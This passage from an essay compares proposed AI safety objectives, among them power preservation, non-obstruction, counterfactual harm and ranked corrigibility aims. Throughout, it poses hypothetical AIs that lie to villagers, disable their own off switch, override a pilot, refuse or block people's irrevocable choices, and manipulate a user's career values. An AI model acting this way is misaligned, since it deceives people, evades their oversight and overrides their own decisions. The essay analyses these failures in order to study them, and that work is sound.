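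This exposes a gap in Cannell's argument from the limit. The composer and the farmer benefit from the same plan while they are growing up, but eventually the composer needs a piano and the farmer needs a tractor. Power is useful for almost any goal because people can use it up to reach that goal, and an AI that only increases their power has no reason to let them. Cannell accepts that empowerment is a good guide only to people's long-term values, which is why his title includes "almost". He suggests having the AI learn people's short-term values, which he thinks are much easier to model.

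Designers would then have to decide where the short term ends, and experiments show that this choice matters a lot. Cannell describes how Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques trained an assistant to increase another agent's choices. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it moved aside and let the other agent walk down a narrow tunnel to a reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent in a tunnel has few places to go. A critic of Cannell's post cites another experiment, in which Yuqing Du and colleagues trained a copilot for a simulated moon landing. When they gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions.

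Cannell replied that the landing game is too short to be a fair test. In a longer one, a craft that hovered would run out of fuel and crash, so the copilot would learn to land. That is probably right about the landing game, because landing keeps the pilot alive and able to do other things. But the reply doesn't apply to Clara's vows, which leave her with fewer options however far ahead the AI looks.

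His better reply is that a lot of apparent spending is exchange. Dinner with friends turns money into friendship, and an expensive submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. The clearest exception he gives is a costly meal eaten alone at home. Commitments can also increase power. A couple who can bind themselves to repay a loan can borrow the money for a house, and a promise lets other people make plans. But people don't always make commitments in order to gain something later. Someone who leaves a career to look after a dying parent may gain no useful options from it and still think it was the best thing she ever did.

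One commenter pointed out that a person might also want less power because she wants others to have it instead, or because she knows it would corrupt her. Charlie Steiner added that an AI that wants people to be powerful is better off if they never want to use their power. That would give it a reason to persuade them to want power for its own sake.

Accepting death is the hardest case, because it gives up every remaining option. The commenter JenniferRM imagined someone who decides, after 500 years of proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, that she has lived long enough. Cannell agreed that an AI aimed only at empowering her would always oppose her giving up, and argued that a fully aligned AI would prevent it too. His example is Bob, who wants to die only because a cosmic ray has caused a tumor in his brain. Before the tumor, Bob would have wanted the AI to protect him, and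 now he would probably choose a cure if he could have one.

This is a strong argument for treating an illness that makes someone want to die, but it is much less convincing when a patient with an incurable disease calmly refuses another month of painful treatment. An AI that maximizes people's power would have to oppose both wishes, because death leaves a person with zero bits of power. JenniferRM also thought that an AI's design has already failed if people have to overpower it or bargain with it to get something they might reasonably want.

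### Maximizing power and not reducing it

Many of these harms result from making people's power the AI's goal, so a weaker rule would prevent them. Suppose an AI has some other task, and the rule is only that it must not leave people with less long-term power than they would have if it did nothing. This rule would give it no reason to push Clara to save her money. If she takes the vows without its help, the AI hasn't caused her loss of power and so hasn't broken the rule. The table compares the two kinds of AI.

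| Situation | AI that maximizes human power | AI that only avoids reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks someone's way | Fetches the key | May do nothing |
| Someone wants to spend her savings | Tries to prevent it | Has no reason to interfere |
| Someone is likely to use the off switch | Disables the switch if losing its help would cost her more | May disable the switch if that helps its task |
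| A lie would help people cooperate | Tells the lie | May tell the lie if that helps its task |
| Someone asks for dangerous equipment | Refuses if she would probably lose power | Refuses in the same cases |
| Someone asks for help with an irrevocable choice | Delays or tries to prevent it | Refuses to help |

The weaker rule loses some benefits. The robot in the grid could leave the door locked forever unless somebody asked it to fetch the key. The rule also has to cover only losses that the AI causes. If it prohibited every loss of human power, the AI would again have to keep Clara out of the convent.

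An AI under the weaker rule can still deceive people and disable its off switch, because the rule forbids only what lowers people's long-term power. If disabling the pause button would raise a person's expected power, the AI is free to do it. It has no motive to do so for her sake, but its task can give it a reason. An AI that makes paperclips, for example, makes fewer of them while it is paused. The maximizer disabled the button because it calculated that this would raise her power, and under the weaker rule the same calculation makes disabling it permissible. A rule that protected the options people have today would forbid this, since pausing the AI is one of those options.

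The rule also still makes the AI refuse some requests. Suppose Clara asks the AI to send in her application to the convent and sign her house over to her sister. She keeps her 5 bits of power if the AI does nothing and ends up with 2 if it helps, so it must refuse. If a human lawyer would do the paperwork anyway, the AI's help makes no difference to her power, and the rule allows it. The rule is therefore most restrictive when people have nobody else to ask.

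An AI might be giving a drug every morning to the patient who refuses treatment. Whether the rule lets it stop depends on what counts as doing nothing, regardless of what she asked for. If doing nothing means continuing the doses, stopping would reduce her power, so the rule forbids it. If doing nothing means giving no more doses, the rule lets the AI stop.

A refusal is less intrusive than an attempt to stop someone, but the difference shrinks as people come to depend on AI. If one system ran the only hospital, bank and land registry in town, it could keep Clara from giving up her old life just by refusing each of her requests.

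## What would have to be added for the guarantee to hold?

An AI that preserves human power could still change what people value, cause suffering or hurt beings whose power nobody measures. It could also shift power from some people to others, or do harm by going too far to protect power. Researchers have proposed several conditions that designers could add, though most of these researchers had other problems in mind.

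### Checking every goal separately

Most measures of power combine a person's prospects across many goals, which is why a painted door could make up for Ines's missing tablets. In 2020 Turner described a condition called non-obstruction that rules out such exchanges. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S

Here V(P, on) is how well a person would achieve goal P if she had that goal and the AI were running. V(P, off) is how well she would achieve it if nobody had switched the AI on.

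Turner illustrates the idea with a small game. If a person leaves the AI off, she can choose between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI decides, and it can also pick pancakes. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs every goal that ranks donuts or dogs higher, and one that always picks dogs obstructs any goal that ranks donuts above dogs. The AI can avoid obstructing any goal she might have only if it lets her influence the outcome.

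This condition protects Ines, because she cannot live free of pain without her tablets, and no other option can make up for that. It also protects the dying patient who is too weak to act. Her power is zero bits with or without morphine, but she does much worse by the goal of a peaceful death if the AI diverts the morphine.

Non-obstruction also lets people use up their power. An AI that had to preserve Clara's power would refuse to send her application to the convent. Under Turner's condition, the AI can help, because Clara does better with its help if she wants to join, and if she wants something else, she never asks for it.

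Whether the condition covers Ruth depends on how V describes her behavior. If V assumes she follows the best possible plan for becoming a nurse, she stops talking to her assistant and loses nothing. If V describes what she would really do, a Ruth who starts out wanting to be a nurse ends up in advertising, so the assistant has obstructed her. Turner seems to intend the second reading, since in his example of manipulation a shopper ends up buying blue shoes no matter which shoes she wanted at first. But on that reading, the condition would also forbid an honest assistant from telling Ruth that nursing would ruin her back, because this too makes her less likely to become a nurse.

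A strict version can forbid good advice. Suppose a town doesn't know whether it will eventually want a park or a harbor. Its current plan would produce the best possible park but only 40% of the best possible harbor. An AI knows a plan that would give the town 99% of the park or 90% of the harbor, depending on which it wants, but mentioning this plan would slightly lower the town's prospects for a park. Turner suggested allowing a small margin for such cases, and a margin of 2% would let the AI mention the plan.

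The condition compares turning the AI on with leaving it off, which creates another problem. If another AI would otherwise kill everyone, an AI that kills everyone first may count as non-obstructive. Turner acknowledges this, and also that several non-obstructive systems could do harm together. He offered the condition to help explain why people want AI they can correct. He didn't offer it as a rule for an AI to follow, because nobody can work out what a person would do under every possible goal.

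Somebody also has to choose S. Turner imagines an AI that obstructs only people who want to torture, and most people would prefer that AI to one that obstructs nobody. When many people are involved, the choice is unavoidable because their goals can conflict. If Ann wants to own the most successful shop in town, an AI that helps Bea's shop obstructs her. Designers who leave envious or cruel goals out of S are deciding which human wishes deserve protection.

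### Giving some goals more weight

Designers could instead keep a single total and adopt the compromise that Heitzig and Potham mention, replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the AI's changing beliefs about what people want. Designers could set the rates at which the AI learns and forgets these goals. The results would range from an AI that knows nothing about anyone's goals and simply empowers people to an assistant that serves the goals it has learned.

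Suppose Ines's door stays red unless the AI offers her a choice of color. An AI that knows nothing about her goals assigns a 50% chance to her wanting a blue door and 50% to her wanting to be free of pain. Weighted by those chances, she can attain half of the goals with tablets and no choice of door, and half with a choice of door and no tablets, so her power is the same in both cases. But if the AI is 99% sure that she wants to be free of pain, taking away her tablets and offering her the choice of door reduces the attainable share from 99% to 1%, a loss of about 6.6 bits.

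But likelihood is a poor guide to importance. On a given morning, a man might have a 95% chance of wanting coffee and a 1% chance of wanting emergency surgery. With an exponent of 2, making his coffee machine 91% reliable instead of 90% adds about 0.017 to the sum, while closing the operating theater subtracts at most 0.01. To prevent this trade-off, designers would have to weight goals by how much they matter, which requires knowing more than what people are likely to want.

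Value change also becomes more dangerous when the AI learns people's goals. If Ruth's four careers have equal weight, she loses 2 bits when all of them except advertising are closed to her. Suppose her assistant has persuaded her to prefer advertising, and the AI now gives it a weight of 97% and the other careers 1% each. She then loses only about 0.04 bits when those three are closed. Slower learning would delay this effect, but it would also delay the AI's response when Ruth changes her mind through her own reasoning.

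Weighting brings back the three problems that led Heitzig and Potham to avoid learning people's actual goals: goals change, are hard to identify from behavior and can't be predicted with certainty.

### Protecting what people need by name

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which are things a person must be able to do or be to live with dignity. They include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment. The list also explicitly mentions the ability to avoid unnecessary pain. A guarantee based on it would forbid an AI from pushing anyone below a minimum level of any of these capabilities.

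London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the approach to AI with a formal model. What a person manages to do or be depends on her resources, how she uses them, her own characteristics and the society she lives in. For example, a two-story house provides safe shelter for someone with strong legs but may become dangerous as she ages. A person's freedom is the set of all combinations of doings and beings she could achieve.

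In the model, everyone has a claim to reach a minimum in each of several areas of life, and a surplus in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another. If relief from severe pain is one of these areas, no number of door colors can compensate Ines for losing her tablets. Because each person has her own claim, an AI also can't push one villager below the minimum to enrich another. It could still widen inequality among people who are above the minimum.

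London and Heidari also distinguish real assistance from coercion, deception, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism, which gives them terms for several harms that measures of power miss. But they want their model to help ethicists and engineers talk to each other. They say they don't intend developers to turn it into an automated check, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries.

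Heitzig and Potham object that this approach requires an AI that deeply understands the concepts involved, and that the list is difficult to compile. The list also protects only abilities, so it doesn't rule out an AI persuading Ines to stop taking her tablets, since she would still be able to avoid pain. Designers could require that she be free of pain, but then the AI might have a reason to medicate people who refuse treatment. And the dying patient can't exercise any ability, so protecting her means protecting the state she is in.

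Nussbaum extended the approach to animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), so a list could cover caged hens. Designers would need to know what a good life is for a hen and decide how much people should give up for it.

### Penalizing false beliefs

An AI that maximizes human power might lie to a fishing village to stop everyone from overfishing. To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the difference between what people expect others to do and what the AI's own model predicts. Suppose the fishers believe there is a 90% chance that their neighbors will cut the nets of anyone who overfishes, while the AI puts it at 10%. The gap is about 2.5 bits by a standard measure of divergence. The AI will still lie if the benefit exceeds the penalty, so its honesty depends on how heavily designers weight the penalty. The penalty also gives the AI a reason to share what it knows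 about how people behave.

This addition needs almost no knowledge of human values, but it solves only a small part of the problem. Ruth's assistant never lied to her, and she could come to want a different career even if her beliefs about other people were perfectly accurate. The penalty also treats the AI's model as the truth, so if the model is wrong and the fishers are right, the AI scores better by persuading them to share its mistake.

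Designers could extend the penalty to all beliefs, including those about nursing, illness or the AI itself. They would then have to decide which beliefs matter most, because otherwise an AI could offset a lie about a patient's diagnosis by teaching her many facts about the tides.

### Comparing people with how they would have fared

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm directly. They compare how well off a person is with how well off she would have been if the AI had taken a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard medical practice:

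expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

U is the person's utility, a score for how good each outcome is for her. Because of the maximum, the formula counts only cases where the AI left her worse off.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment has an expected harm of zero and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it.

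To make an AI avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ at 1, the safe treatment scores 0.8 and the dangerous one 0.7. This objective doesn't always favor the less risky action. In another example, Alice expects an investment to return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, which never leaves her worse off, or cancel the investment and give her $80. Canceling removes all the risk, but it leaves Alice worse off about 58% of the time, because the investment would have returned more than $80.

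The measure detects the harm to Ines that bits of power miss. If a life without pain scores 8 and a life in pain scores 2, taking away her tablets does 6 points of harm, and giving her a choice of door worth 0.1 only reduces this to 5.9. But the AI needs to know her utility function, a requirement that a goal-agnostic measure was designed to avoid. It also needs a causal model, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Richens and colleagues can put an upper bound on the harm when the model is unknown, but the AI still needs the utilities.

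The amount of harm measured can depend heavily on which of a person's ratings are used. Moving Ruth from nursing to advertising did 8 points of harm by her old ratings and none by her new ones. The measure also can't determine whether an AI harmed people who would never have existed without it. And because harm is only penalized, the AI may still cause it for a large enough benefit. With λ at 1, a point of harm is worth causing if it brings more than two points of benefit.

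### Ranking several safety aims

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines several conditions and proves results about them. A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic model, an AI can act at once, ask a person for approval or switch itself off. It has five aims, in order of priority:

- Wait for approval.
- Keep the off switch working.
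- Tell the truth.
- Avoid changing the prospects for a varied set of other goals.
- Do the task well.

The aim of not changing how well other goals can be achieved extends Turner's attainable utility preservation to an AI that can't observe the whole state of the world. Of the five aims, it is the closest to preserving power, although it penalizes improvements as well as losses.

Each aim has a weight, and large gaps between the weights keep the AI from sacrificing safety for its task. For example, if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact on other goals has size 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the conditions. The AI then loses 20 points by acting without approval instead of waiting, and it can gain at most 19: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task.

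Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the AI's best policy in a single round is always to wait for approval, keep the switch working and tell the truth. Proving that people also benefit on average requires two more assumptions. The person must switch the AI off whenever, given what she knows, the proposed action is worse than shutdown, and shutdown itself must not be harmful on average. Without such assumptions, a corrigible AI won't necessarily benefit people. Turner gives the example of an AI that hurts one random person every day but never resists being switched off.

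A further theorem covers many rounds, successors that inherit the same aims, and small errors in learning and planning, but its conditions can be met only if the AI cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. The theorem requires the safety margin for low impact to be greater than 2γ / (1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is the AI's discount rate. That margin is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and the combined weights are always more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi suggests wider gaps between the weights for more patient systems, but these also raise the combined weights, so the limit remains.

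The bound on failures also weakens quickly. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the combined error by about 1.1 billion before the formula divides it by the safety margins. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. As the theorem defines its terms, the worst round has to be as good for people as the best possible round, and even then the error must be zero. The single-round result is therefore much stronger evidence for the design than the result about long deployments.

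Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses a hypothetical AI that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running, and no general procedure can determine this for every program. Engineers can still prove properties of particular systems, or check behavior over a limited number of steps.

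This guarantee also fails to prevent most of the harms that a power guarantee allows. Ruth's assistant could tell her only the truth, ask for her approval each time and still change what she wants. The proof of benefit assumes that the overseer judges actions by a fixed score, but a person whose values have shifted would approve of things she once rejected. The proof also assumes a single overseer, so the guarantee doesn't protect bystanders or hens unless she cares about them. The design does better at preventing an AI from disabling its own off switch for people's benefit, because it gives the switch priority over the task.

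### Does any addition avoid judging what is good?

Under a rule that treats all goals alike, taking away someone's pain relief is no different from curing their pain. Non-obstruction comes closest to escaping this problem, because it protects Ines's tablets without ranking them above anything else. But if S contains every goal, non-obstruction also protects the goals opposed to good ones. For example, an AI that eradicated malaria would obstruct the goal of keeping malaria in existence. To permit the eradication of malaria but forbid the loss of the tablets, designers have to leave some goals out of S, which requires a judgment about what is good.

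The other additions involve the same trade-off between how much they protect people and how much designers must specify about what is good for them. A counterfactual measure of harm can detect almost any injury to a person if designers supply a complete account of what is good for her. A capability list requires a less complete account but protects her from less. The belief penalty and the highest-ranked of Nayebi's aims require very little knowledge of values, but they would leave Ines in pain.

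Turner once guessed, with low confidence, that designers of impact measures might have to give up one of three things: allowing large effects, doing without a ready-made way of describing the world, or avoiding assumptions about human values. None of the proposals here shows that an AI can have large effects, avoid all five kinds of harm and remain neutral about what is good.

### How far a short list could go

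A defender of power preservation can accept this and reply that a little knowledge of values may be enough. People who disagree about religion and politics mostly agree that killing, torture, starvation and severe untreated pain are bad. A list of such harms is far shorter than a full description of human values, and it only has to cover what an AI must not do to anyone, not what makes a life excellent.

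Preserved power would then make up for what the list leaves out. Suppose the list omits noise, and an AI builds factories that hum all night. Residents who can still complain, vote and switch the machines off can have noise added to the list. The list also protects people from harms that they couldn't undo later or are in no position to report. Using both safeguards is more plausible than relying on either alone, since a fixed list would never improve and power alone allows terrible things to happen before anyone corrects them.

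Recognizing the listed harms may also be easier than it once seemed. Heitzig and Potham worry about approaches that need a deep understanding of meaning, but observe that systems based on language models already understand social norms. Such a system could probably tell that a patient without painkillers is suffering, though getting it to act reliably on that knowledge is a separate problem.

The defense is weakest where people are unlikely to correct the omission. Someone whose values an AI has changed may see nothing to correct, and people don't widely agree on what they owe to hens or conscious programs. Even when people agree that something is a harm, the list still needs a threshold for it. If the list forbids pain above 7 on a scale of 10, an AI that saves money by withholding painkillers has a reason to leave people with pain at 6.9.

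The table compares the additions under generous assumptions: designers choose the goals, weights, thresholds and utilities sensibly, apply each condition to every person where they can, and give the AI accurate predictions. "Partly closed" means an addition prevents some forms of the harm but permits others.

| Harm | Non-obstruction | Goal weighting | Capability list | Belief penalty | Counterfactual harm | Nayebi's ranked aims |
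|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value change | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Suffering | Closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| Uncounted beings | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Uneven distribution | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Harm by protection | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed |
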